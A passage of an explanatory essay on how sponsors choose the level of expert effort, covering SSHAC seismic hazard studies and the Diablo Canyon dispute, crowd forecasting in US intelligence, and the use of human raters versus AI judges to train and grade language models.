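At the first Level 3 workshop, the team and outside specialists identify the important issues and the available data. At the second, advocates of rival models defend them under questioning. The team then builds a preliminary model, which the reviewers challenge at the third workshop. A Level 3 study also includes at least four formal working meetings and a final briefing for the reviewers. Level 4 uses the same workshops, but each expert or small team produces a separate logic tree. A facilitator combines the trees, normally with equal weights and without the seed questions of Cooke's method.

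The largest increase in cost and effort comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 study needs about six people, including a project manager and an analyst to do the calculations. A Level 3 study of both parts needs at least 18, not counting the outside experts who speak at the workshops. Many of these people need separate contracts, and all of them have to agree on meeting dates. The NRC compares the costs only in words, calling Level 3 "significantly greater" than Level 2, so a sponsor cannot get a dollar figure for the increase from its guidelines.

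Two Level 4 studies each took four years. Hanks and colleagues describe one, for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had 18 experts on earthquake sources and seven on ground motion. The other, PEGASOS, covered four Swiss nuclear plants and had 21 experts. The Swiss regulator, not the sponsors, insisted on Level 4 for PEGASOS.

A lower level does not always save time. EPRI chose Level 3 for a ground-motion study because it considered Level 4 too expensive and Level 2 inadequate for results that would affect every nuclear site in the eastern United States. The study took four years, even though it had a core team of three and covered only ground motion. The organisers later added rounds of review by the outside experts, which moved the project partway towards Level 4.

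### How the sponsor chooses

The NRC lists five factors for the sponsor to consider: how dangerous a failure of the facility would be, how complex and uncertain the science is, what the regulator requires, how concerned the public is, and how much time and money are available. It calls them "qualitative and subjective" and gives no formula for combining them.

The choice is easy in two of the NRC's examples. The sponsor of an ordinary building with a small budget and little public concern would choose a low level of effort, while the sponsor of a new nuclear plant under heavy scrutiny in an area of complicated geology would choose a high one. The NRC's harder case is a nuclear plant in a country with weak regulation, where the science is very uncertain, the public is watching closely and the sponsor is short of time. The sponsor then has to weigh a faster schedule against the risk of public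 opposition or a refusal by the regulator. Hanks and colleagues write that the level depends "first and foremost" on the time available and the resources that the sponsor will commit.

They also accept that the choice belongs to the sponsor "who will be paying for it", but recommend deciding jointly with the regulator so the sponsor can reasonably expect the results to meet the requirements. The NRC endorses this advice.

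If a study underestimates the hazard, people who live near the plant bear much of the possible harm. The sponsor therefore has the same reason to pay for too little effort as the developer in the invented example, who declined the better panel. But the NRC's review gives the sponsor a financial reason to pay for a higher level, although the sponsor still makes the formal choice. An owner who uses a low level for a safety-critical facility can expect a longer review and will have to do more to show that the study met its goals.

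A sponsor can also influence the result without meaning to. Some owners choose a standard reactor design, already certified for a certain strength of shaking, before the hazard study is finished. The NRC warns that the experts may then favor a model that keeps the estimated shaking below that strength. It recommends that the experts not see the actual hazard figures midway through the project. Analysts can instead divide the results by a reference value to show the experts how much each assumption matters.

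### Assurance and accuracy

The main benefit of a Level 3 or 4 study is regulatory assurance, which the NRC defines as confidence that the study has properly considered the data, models and methods of the wider technical community and has appropriately represented the range of defensible interpretations. This is different from accuracy, which depends on whether the ground will shake as often as the study predicts.

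The NRC says there is "no quantitative test" to prove that a study has captured the right range, and that if one existed, nobody would need the study. Confidence has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the reviewers' endorsement. The reviewers must decide whether the team has justified its model, but they do not have to agree with it.

According to Hanks and colleagues, the only way to verify that a study had captured the range of expert views would be to repeat it with different experts, which nobody had done by 2009. An independent repeat would be hard to staff. By their count, only five or six people in the United States stood out as leaders in ground motion, and the same names had been appearing in major studies for at least 20 years. Even if two panels agreed, they could share the same mistake.

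Waiting for earthquakes is not much help either. Suppose that 60 plants each have an estimate of the shaking that should occur once in 10,000 years, and that somebody monitors all of them for 50 years. That gives 3,000 plant-years, in which correct estimates would lead one to expect 0.3 cases of stronger shaking. If the true rate were three times as high everywhere, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing none. A tenfold error at every plant would probably show up, but an error at a single plant almost certainly would not. (This treats the plants as independent, which neighbouring plants are not.)

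There are still reasons to expect the higher levels to be more accurate. A team that has to face the advocates of rival models is less likely to overlook one, and reviewers who ask about the limits of an estimate can correct some of the experts' overconfidence. But the evidence for this is mostly the experience of people who work on such studies. Kevin Coppersmith, for example, is a consultant in the field who co-wrote both the NRC's guidelines and the report by Hanks and colleagues. Cooke's method at least has a record, however imperfect, on held-out questions, while a SSHAC study can succeed at any level without anyone scoring the experts against known answers.

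Even if a team follows every step of a high-level study, the regulator (the NRC) can accept it, accept it with exceptions, or reject it. The NRC considers rejecting a properly conducted study highly unlikely. The sponsor therefore pays extra for a better chance of approval, probably a shorter review, and results that are less likely to need revision soon afterwards.

### The regulator narrows the choice after Fukushima

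In March 2012, a year after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, the NRC sent the owners of every operating US power reactor a formal request for information under section 50.54(f) of its regulations. In response, the owners reassessed the earthquake hazard at their sites according to current NRC guidance. Some relied on existing regional Level 3 studies, and others commissioned new ones. As a result, every US nuclear power plant now has a Level 3 study.

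The NRC's guidelines are not legally binding, and they still describe the level of effort as the sponsor's decision. For an American power reactor, though, the sponsor has little choice. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues, writing from Britain, describe Level 3 or 4 as an NRC requirement.

### Three ways to spend less

Owners can share the most expensive part of the work, a regional model of earthquake sources. Sharing costs each plant less, but any mistake in the model affects all of them. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored a Level 3 model for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Work began in 2008 with a team of about fifteen, and the NRC published the model in 2012. A plant's owner then adds nearby faults and local soil conditions in a Level 2 study. Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues explain in *Proposed Risk-Informed Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation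 Methodology* (2016) that the result still counts as Level 3 as long as the local study adds to the regional model without changing it.

The British regulator sets goals and lets operators decide how to meet them, so the developer of Hinkley Point C, a new nuclear plant in south-west England, was free to use a process between Levels 2 and 3. Its contractor assembled a team about as large as a Level 3 study would have, but interviewed eleven outside experts individually instead of bringing them together to debate. Each expert approved a written summary of what they had said. Two experienced reviewers followed the work throughout, and the regulator's representatives could watch the workshops. Two groups also calculated the hazard separately with different software. Their results typically differed by less than 1% and never by more than 5%, which is good evidence that the arithmetic was right,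 but the comparison didn't test the model that both groups used.

The Hinkley Point study took 21 months and, according to Aldama-Bustos and colleagues, cost considerably less than a Level 3 study. The regulator approved it, which shows that a regulator may accept a cheaper study. Most of these authors worked for the contractor and one for the developer, so they are not neutral judges of the study's success. They acknowledge that earlier studies of the site and completed ground investigations saved time. They also let some outside experts both advise the team and help the reviewers, because the schedule was tight and few experts were available. Nobody ran a full Level 3 study, so it is unknown whether one would have given a different estimate.

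A third way to save money is to avoid repeating a study unnecessarily. US Department of Energy nuclear facilities must review their hazard assessments at least every ten years. For Idaho National Laboratory, Kammerer and colleagues proposed starting with a Level 1 or 2 study, with independent reviewers involved throughout. The laboratory would use that study to check whether there are new data, models or methods, whether these change the inputs, whether the technical justification has changed, and whether the estimated hazard has changed significantly.

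Their method also accounts for how much shaking the building can withstand. The laboratory compares the new hazard estimate with the shaking the designers allowed for and with what current standards would require of a new facility. It then checks whether the overall risk is acceptable. One possible target is a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 a year for the lowest of the three classes of facility it covers, and one in 100,000 for the highest. A facility might still meet its target even if the estimated shaking has increased.

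This is close to a value-of-information test, where the decision is whether to change the building. But Kammerer and colleagues say that nobody should use the cheap study for design or safety assessment. They still require Level 3 for a new facility, or when the review shows that an old one needs modifications or a new design basis.

### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had planned to close Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant on the California coast, when the two reactors' operating licences expired in 2024 and 2025. In 2022, a state law, Senate Bill 846, provided a $1.4 billion loan to keep the plant running. The law also required PG&E to "conduct an updated seismic assessment", but that clause does not specify a SSHAC level.

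PG&E had already completed a Level 3 study of the area's earthquake sources in 2015. According to PG&E (2025), the new assessment ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and followed best practice for a Level 1 study. The state's water department and the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which the state set up, reviewed the plan. PG&E had good reason to start at Level 1, since the NRC recommends that as the first step in deciding whether to replace a Level 3 study. PG&E concluded that the plant needed no seismic upgrades.

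Peter Bird, an emeritus geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, disagreed. In June 2023, on behalf of the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, he told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that PG&E needed to commission a new SSHAC study of earthquake sources. He expected it to show a greater hazard and lead to expensive reinforcement of the plant. Bird repeated the argument in *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024), after PG&E published its new assessment.

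PG&E's model deals mainly with strike-slip faults, where two blocks of the earth's crust slide past each other. Bird argues that thrust faults, where compression pushes one block up over another, contribute just as much to the area's earthquakes and may lie at shallow depth beneath the Diablo Canyon plant. The ground above such a fault can shake extremely hard. He compares the hills beside the plant to Japan's Noto Peninsula, where a large earthquake struck in 2024. He says PG&E is wrong to assume that the hills rise as a rigid block, and wrong to dismiss satellite measurements of ground movement as a guide to the hazard at a single site.

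In 2018 PG&E estimated the chance of an earthquake damaging a reactor core at 2.8 in 100,000 a year. Bird puts it at 1.4 in 1,000 a year, about 50 times as high, which comes to 0.7% over five years. He estimates that a large thrust earthquake will occur near the plant about once every 715 years. His rate of core damage is the same, so he is in effect assuming that every such earthquake would damage the core. A new study of earthquake sources could test his estimate of how often these earthquakes occur, but it would not show whether the plant could survive the shaking.

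Bird spoke at one of the existing Level 3 study's workshops in 2012, three years before PG&E completed the model he now criticises, and presented his estimates of how the region's crust is deforming. Hearing from critics is part of what makes a Level 3 study reassuring to a regulator, but it doesn't show that the team judged the criticism correctly. The team was right to give Bird's argument little weight if it was mistaken, but if he is right, the study badly underestimated the hazard even though the team followed the process.

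Bird's strongest argument for a new study is that PG&E's cheaper assessment again left out the shallow thrust faults. A quick check can find new data, but it will not expose a mistaken assumption that the people doing it share. The safety committee found in March 2024 that no upgrades were needed, and Bird complains that it relied entirely on PG&E's own peer review. But the committee does have expertise, since a CPUC resolution lists Robert Budnitz, the first author of the 1997 SSHAC guidelines, as a sitting member. A new Level 3 team, with PG&E again as its sponsor, might also hear Bird's case again and reach the same conclusion as the first team.

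The CPUC adopted its *Decision Conditionally Approving Extended Operations at Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2023) on 14 December 2023 without waiting for either study. PG&E finished its assessment the following month. The vote was 3–0, with one commissioner abstaining and one absent, as the Santa Barbara Independent reported in *NRC Accepts PG&E's Application for Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2023). The commissioners' main reason was that without the plant California could run short of electricity during heat waves or wildfires.

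Senate Bill 846 also required the commission to determine whether extended operation would cost too much to justify. The commission replied that it did not yet have enough information. One reason, according to the decision as quoted by the local news site Noozhawk, was that the safety committee had not recommended any seismic upgrades at that point. So the commission approved the extension before anyone had established whether the plant would need the expensive reinforcements that Bird predicted.

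Bird's 2024 testimony was part of a later case about how much of the cost PG&E could recover from its customers. The commission ruled in December 2024, and PG&E, Mothers for Peace and the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility all asked it to reconsider. In July 2025, the CPUC's *Order Modifying and Denying Rehearing of Decision 24-12-033* (2025) modified the decision but denied their requests.

Challenging the sponsor's choice was also expensive. Mothers for Peace claimed $481,535 for its work on the 2023 case. A proposed version of the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* would award it $179,345, or 37% of the claim.

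## Crowd forecasting in US intelligence, more accurate and not adopted

The owner of an American reactor must choose a level of study, and the regulator can reject the result. US intelligence agencies spent the 2010s developing two new ways to forecast world events, but nobody had a comparable duty to decide whether to use them.

Intelligence agencies normally present their judgments in written reports. Analysts, often from several agencies, agree on the text and usually express likelihood in words. A 2015 directive ties these words to percentages, but *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) argues that the ranges are too vague, since "likely" covers 55 to 80%. Crowd forecasting collects numerical forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people and combines them into one probability. Its supporters want it to supplement the reports,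 so the extra work would be running the platform, writing questions whose answers can be checked later, and getting busy people to answer them.

### The market and the tournament

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the first to try crowd forecasting. In 2003 it set up a prediction market on political events, then closed it the same year amid controversy over betting on national security.

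In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched another market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, with the office that oversees analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. It ran on a classified network, and participants traded in points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. POGO's *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* (2026) describes how real money can tempt people to trade on military information in today's public markets. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the intelligence market, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz's *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). Funding ended in 2020.

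IARPA also ran a forecasting tournament for research teams from 2010 to 2015, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE). Thousands of amateurs answered about 500 questions, such as whether Syria's President Assad would still be in power at the end of the following year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. In *Superforecasting*, a public talk, Tetlock (2015) said that senior intelligence officials had opposed the tournament and that younger staff had pushed it through.

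### How each method arrives at a probability

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay one point if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 0.60, someone who thinks the event has a 75% chance will buy, which pushes the price up, and someone who thinks it has a 40% chance will sell, which pushes it down. The current price serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability.

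Traders can deal with each other, as on a stock exchange, or with a program that always quotes a price. A common formula for the program is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

price = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b))

Here q is the number of contracts the program has sold on the event minus the number it has sold against the event, and b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. If b is 100 and nobody has traded, the price is 0.50. A trader who believes the chance is 70% should keep buying until the price reaches 0.70, which takes about 85 contracts and costs 51 points. The trader gains 34 points if the event happens and loses the 51 if it doesn't. Any further contracts would cost more than the trader thinks they are worth, so the best strategy is to move the price to one's own estimate. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters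 and 147 questions, in which markets that used this rule were more accurate than those in which people traded with each other.

A prediction poll asks people for their probabilities, which is easier for them than trading. The organiser then combines the answers. If three forecasters say 40%, 60% and 90%, equal weighting gives 63%. If the third has a much better record and gets three times the weight of each of the others, the result is 74%. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to its best performers, whom it called superforecasters. Its algorithm also moved the combined figure further from 50%, on the reasoning that people who each know only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. The project also trained forecasters to use base rates and avoid common biases, and found that they did better in teams.

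Like Cooke's method, the poll gives more weight to people with better records. But its organisers don't need separate seed questions, because the outcomes of most forecasts are known within months.

### Comparing the market with intelligence reports

The main evidence that the market was more accurate than the default comes from Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports produced between October 2012 and May 2014, each written jointly by leading experts from several agencies. The market's administrators posted the questions for participants to forecast.

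The reports rarely gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts, who did not use the market, to supply them. Each analyst made a personal forecast, read the report, and stated the probability it seemed to imply. They then adjusted that probability for events since publication and made a new forecast of their own. Between one and four analysts answered each question. Stastny and Lehner compared each reading with the market's probability on the same day.

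The table shows two measures of error, and lower is better for both. The average error is based on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score squares that distance, so it penalises large errors more heavily. The Brier scores come from a later reanalysis, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019).

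| Forecast | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Report, as readers understood it | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Report, adjusted by readers for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | – | 0.150 |

The market clearly beat the reports on both measures. It also had newer information, since the administrators posted the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was largest when the delay was 35 days or less and almost disappeared when the delay was more than 50 days, the opposite of what we would expect if newer information explained the lead. Letting the readers take later events into account closed only a fifth of the gap.

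Neither method did well in absolute terms. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, including only four of the 15 that the market gave a 60 to 80% probability. Answering 20% to every question would have produced an average error of about 0.31, nearly as good as the market's, and a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's. The Brier comparison is rough because Mandel counts each reader's forecasts separately, and nobody could have known in advance that so few of the events would happen. Still, the market was far from accurate enough for a policymaker to change plans because of it.

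### What survives of the accuracy claim

Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, argued that the study could not show whether the market was more accurate than the analysts. People on the market chose which questions to answer and when, could update their forecasts whenever they liked, and got regular feedback. The analysts who wrote the reports had to cover assigned topics, often to a deadline, and answer to their superiors for what they wrote. The market may also have attracted analysts who were already good at forecasting. Any of these differences could have produced the gap in accuracy without any benefit from combining opinions.

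Mandel's more serious objection was about how the readers turned words into numbers. They had just written down their own forecasts, and he doubted that they could put these aside when interpreting a report. The correlation between their personal forecasts and their readings of the report was 0.52. He also pointed out that the readers' own forecasts, made alone and before seeing the report, had about the same Brier score as the market. After reading it, they did slightly better than the market, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

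In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) compare the task to copying temperature forecasts for Toronto from a website. Anyone's own guesses will correlate with the website's forecasts because both will be higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each reader's interpretations with the other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced that reader. The correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both sets of numbers came from the same reader. The squares of these figures differ by about 0.12, so Lehner and Stastny attributed roughly 12% of the variation in the interpretations to the readers' own opinions.

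This answers the objection that the readers mostly reported their own views well, but it does not address self-selection, and it changes what the study measured. Lehner and Stastny say they were testing the reports as readers understood them, whatever the authors had meant, and that narrower claim is well supported. In 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. A policymaker who wanted a probability would have done better to look at the market than to guess what the report implied.

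That doesn't show that the crowd knew more than the experts. If vague wording caused much of the gap, the agencies might have closed part of it by asking analysts to put numerical probabilities in their reports, which costs far less than running a market. Analysts told Lehner and Stastny that they have resisted this partly because readers mistake such numbers for the output of a statistical analysis.

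Mandel proposed a fairer test. Analysts and market participants would answer the same questions, with the analysts using their usual methods. Some analysts would give likelihoods in the approved words and others in percentages, to show how much the words reduced accuracy. He thought this would be easy to design but hard to arrange, because the agencies rarely allow such tests. Three years later, Samotin and colleagues still cited the 2018 study as evidence of the market's accuracy, without mentioning his objections.

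The evidence for the weighted poll is encouraging but comes largely from the people who ran it. Ciocca and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25 to 30%, citing an interview with Tetlock. Crowd forecasts outside government now have a much longer record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which an intelligence agency would want to know about first.

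### Twenty-five explanations

Analysts almost never used either programme. One person who knew the market well estimated that analysts had cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports in its lifetime, or about once for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. None of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

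Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had written or used intelligence reports, from regional analysts to a former National Security Advisor. They sorted the answers under five possible barriers:

| Barrier | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them |
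| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time for a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

Some analysts had reason to see the market as a threat, because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's and would have left a record of who had been wrong. Others didn't think about the market, and one former analyst had assumed the forecasters were "people who were bored".

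With 25 interviews, these percentages represent 15, 14, 12, 2 and 2 people, and the differences among the top three are too small to mean anything. Most interviewees had a connection to forecasting projects or to the researchers, or came recommended by someone who did. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that such people may like crowd forecasting more than most intelligence staff do. All three authors have published with Mellers and Tetlock.

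The wording of the main question also matters, because it asked how new forecasting projects could become permanent, and the researchers inferred the barriers from the remedies people suggested. The 8% figure probably understates the importance of transparency. When the interviewers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who the forecasters were. One said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither programme systematically provided.

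### Nobody's decision

IARPA exists to develop methods, so another office had to take over the market for it to become a regular part of intelligence work. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then concluded that running a finished system was outside their mandate. No other office came forward before the money ran out.

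Nothing in Samotin and colleagues' history shows that anyone with authority over the whole system compared the market's likely benefit with its cost and decided that the benefit was too small. IARPA's leaders decided only that the market wasn't their responsibility. The history gives no reason for the council's withdrawal, though the council may have had doubts about the forecasts. Two interviewees said that no agency is responsible for introducing analytic tools across the intelligence community, and another said that nobody is responsible for a task when everyone shares it.

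Individual analysts could still choose to use the market, but most did not. Their choice makes sense because an analyst who cited the market spent time on an unfamiliar tool and risked criticism if the forecast was wrong, while any benefit went to the officials who read the report and the people their decisions affected. IARPA had already paid for the research, but that funding did not give anyone a reason to use the result.

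The lack of an owner explains the market's closure in 2020 better than it explains the ten years of neglect before it. The market ran throughout those years, and analysts with access could have cited it. An owner might have helped by choosing questions that matched upcoming reports, or by making the forecasts easier to cite, since one interviewee said citing them was a problem. But offices may also have not wanted the market because so few senior officials were asking for its forecasts. Samotin and colleagues consider this lack of interest the most fundamental barrier, and many of their interviewees thought a single senior supporter with a budget could overcome it.

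A rule could also create demand for crowd forecasts. Sixty percent of the interviewees would require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others expected that analysts would treat such a rule as a formality, or would resent it enough to resist the whole project.

### The case for leaving it out

Some officials reasonably argued that a more accurate probability would not help them. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. If so, the better forecast has no value for those choices, because it would not change them.

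Whether this is right depends on the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that evacuating an embassy costs $30 million and that being caught there by a coup would cost $100 million. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a coup is above 30%, so moving the forecast from 20% to 40% would change the decision. If being caught would cost $1 billion, the threshold drops to 3%, and evacuation is worthwhile under either forecast.

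A probability also leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs, such as why a coup might happen and what could prevent it. Stastny and Lehner's study contains some evidence that reports convey more of this. In 37 cases a reader moved their own forecast away from the one they took the report to imply, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate. One reader started at 60%, took the report to mean 75%, and moved to 25%. These readers had apparently learned something from the report's analysis that its implied forecast did not reflect.

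The choice of questions made the problem worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, says IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over questions more relevant to policy. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

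These are strong arguments against replacing reports with numbers, but hardly anybody proposed that. They are weaker against printing the market's figure beside the analysts' conclusion, where a reader could ignore it. Ciocca and colleagues found that officials most wanted explicit percentages. That seems to contradict the 56% figure for lack of interest, especially since the two studies quote some of the same remarks and apparently used the same interviews. The most likely explanation is that these officials wanted numbers themselves but thought their colleagues did not.

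### Attempts since 2020

The British government launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Ciocca and colleagues call it a success and treat it as a possible model for the United States. One clear advantage was that the government created it for its own analysis and did not have to find a new home for a research project. But the American market was busy too, so a busy platform is weak evidence that forecasts reach ministers or change what they do.

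In the autumn of 2021 the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try crowd forecasting again. Its new platform, INFER, was still under development in June 2022. Ciocca and colleagues recommended that INFER collect forecasts directly instead of running a market, give some context for each probability, and have both classified and unclassified versions. In a later memo, the Federation of American Scientists urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that INFER had not made it a regular part of intelligence analysis. The Federation proposed that an outside research centre, such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run a pilot, and that officials who would use the forecasts help write the questions.

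The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was also the most popular choice when Samotin and colleagues asked who should own a crowd forecasting programme. Ten interviewees named it, and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which is part of ODNI. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported that by October 2026 ODNI was losing influence and had tense relations with the CIA and the White House. Its head of analysis, Trent Maul, was meanwhile gaining authority. Maul might be well placed to add crowd forecasts to ODNI's own reports, but persuading the CIA to use them would be harder.

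## Human raters against AI judges in training and grading models

The intelligence agencies could ignore crowd forecasts, but an AI developer needs judgments of its model's answers, both to train the model and to find out how good it is. People once supplied nearly all of these judgments. Developers now get many of them from an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade another model's output. An AI judge costs so much less than a person that it has become the default for most grading and much of training.

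### Labels for training, grades for evaluation

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers train a model on people's preferences. A rater reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. This choice is a preference label. From many labels the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B is

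P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, A should win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

An occasional wrong label does little damage, but a mistake that raters make regularly ends up in the reward model and then in the main model. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, for instance, the model learns to be wordy.

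Evaluation comes after training or between its stages. Human raters or AI judges grade the model's answers, for example on whether they are correct or harmful. These grades do not change the model directly, but they influence whether the developer releases it and with what safeguards.

According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent. The table shows the cost of 10,000 comparisons at these prices. The last row is based on an assumed expert wage of $120 an hour and ten minutes per comparison. The calibration checks work like the seed questions in Cooke's method.

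| Who judges | Cost of 10,000 comparisons | What the extra money may buy |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | Under $100 | – |
| Five AI judges | Under $500 | Cancels errors that the judges do not share |
| One person per comparison | $10,000 to over $100,000 | Human judgment, including human mistakes |
| Three people per comparison | $30,000 to over $300,000 | Fewer random mistakes and a record of disagreement |
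| Trained experts with calibration checks | About $200,000, plus the checks | Specialist knowledge and evidence of who has it |

### The move to AI labels

Anthropic made the first documented large-scale use of AI labels in 2022, with a method it named Constitutional AI. The company wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to those principles, and Anthropic trained it on the revised versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle from the list, which produced preference labels without a human rater. The reward model learned from a mixture of these AI labels and human labels.

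That mixture left open whether AI labels alone would be enough. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. They trained one version of a small model on each kind of label, and human evaluators compared both versions with the starting model. For summaries, the evaluators preferred the AI-labelled version to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-labelled version 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two versions directly, they preferred each about equally often. In a harmlessness test, 88% of the AI-labelled version's replies were judged harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled version and 64% for the starting model.

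On summaries, the largest AI labelling model agreed with the human rater's choice 78% of the time, and the smallest 63%. An earlier estimate put agreement between people on this task at 73 to 77%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues measured the AI only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and these were presumably easier.

On harmlessness, even the best instructions gave only 72% agreement, yet the AI labels produced the safer model. Lambert's rule of thumb, that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased, suggests a possible reason. Consistent labels may give the reward model a clearer pattern to learn, even if the pattern is slightly wrong.

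Almost anyone can compare two short summaries, but Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

### Where AI judges agree with experts

Later studies in medicine and law mostly support that advice. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared several AI tools' answers to doctors' real questions, and AI judges made the same comparisons. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. The two judges that agreed most with the specialists, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with them of 0.467 and 0.267. The AI judges also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did. An AI judge might be enough for a hospital that only wants the best tool, but not for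 one choosing between the second and the third.

The legal studies are small. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked an AI judge's grades on 50 court appeals. Cohen's kappa was 0.452 on a question with fixed categories. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders each pass half the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.452 means they agree about 73% of the time. On the other measures, rank correlations ranged from 0.453 for consistency with the facts to 0.770 for consistency with the verdict. *AppellateGen* calls the alignment robust, which seems too strong given the low correlation on the facts.

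*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared AI judges with one expert on 30 documents about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement was at best "fair" (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The expert's judgments of a document were stable, while those of the AI judges often varied. The study is too small to establish much, and its AI judges were open models from the Llama, Mixtral and Gemma families, not the strongest available.

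AI judges do better on ordinary conversation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. It also notes that the order of the answers can sway a judge and that judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Reversing the order and averaging the two results, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces the effect of order but not judges' preference for their own text.

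The cheapest remedy to try is a panel of AI judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. In the clinical study, however, the panel's average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, or practically no relationship. Averaging removes only the errors that judges do not share. If each pair of judges' errors correlates at 0.5, five judges reduce the error variance by 40% compared with a single judge, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Equal weighting also lets poor judges make the panel less accurate, as it does with human experts.

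*EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, found that the model DeepSeek v4-Pro agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, which is a common defense of AI judges. But the model rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and it missed the variety of human opinions. The paper calls the high correlation an artifact of these more spread-out scores.

A judge can also pass this test just by being consistent. Suppose half the variation in each person's scores is noise, so two people's scores correlate at 0.5. A noise-free judge whose scores correlate at only 0.75 with the part that people share would correlate at 0.53 with each person's scores. It would seem better than a human rater while missing much of what the raters agree on.

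### What PaperBench paid for its grades

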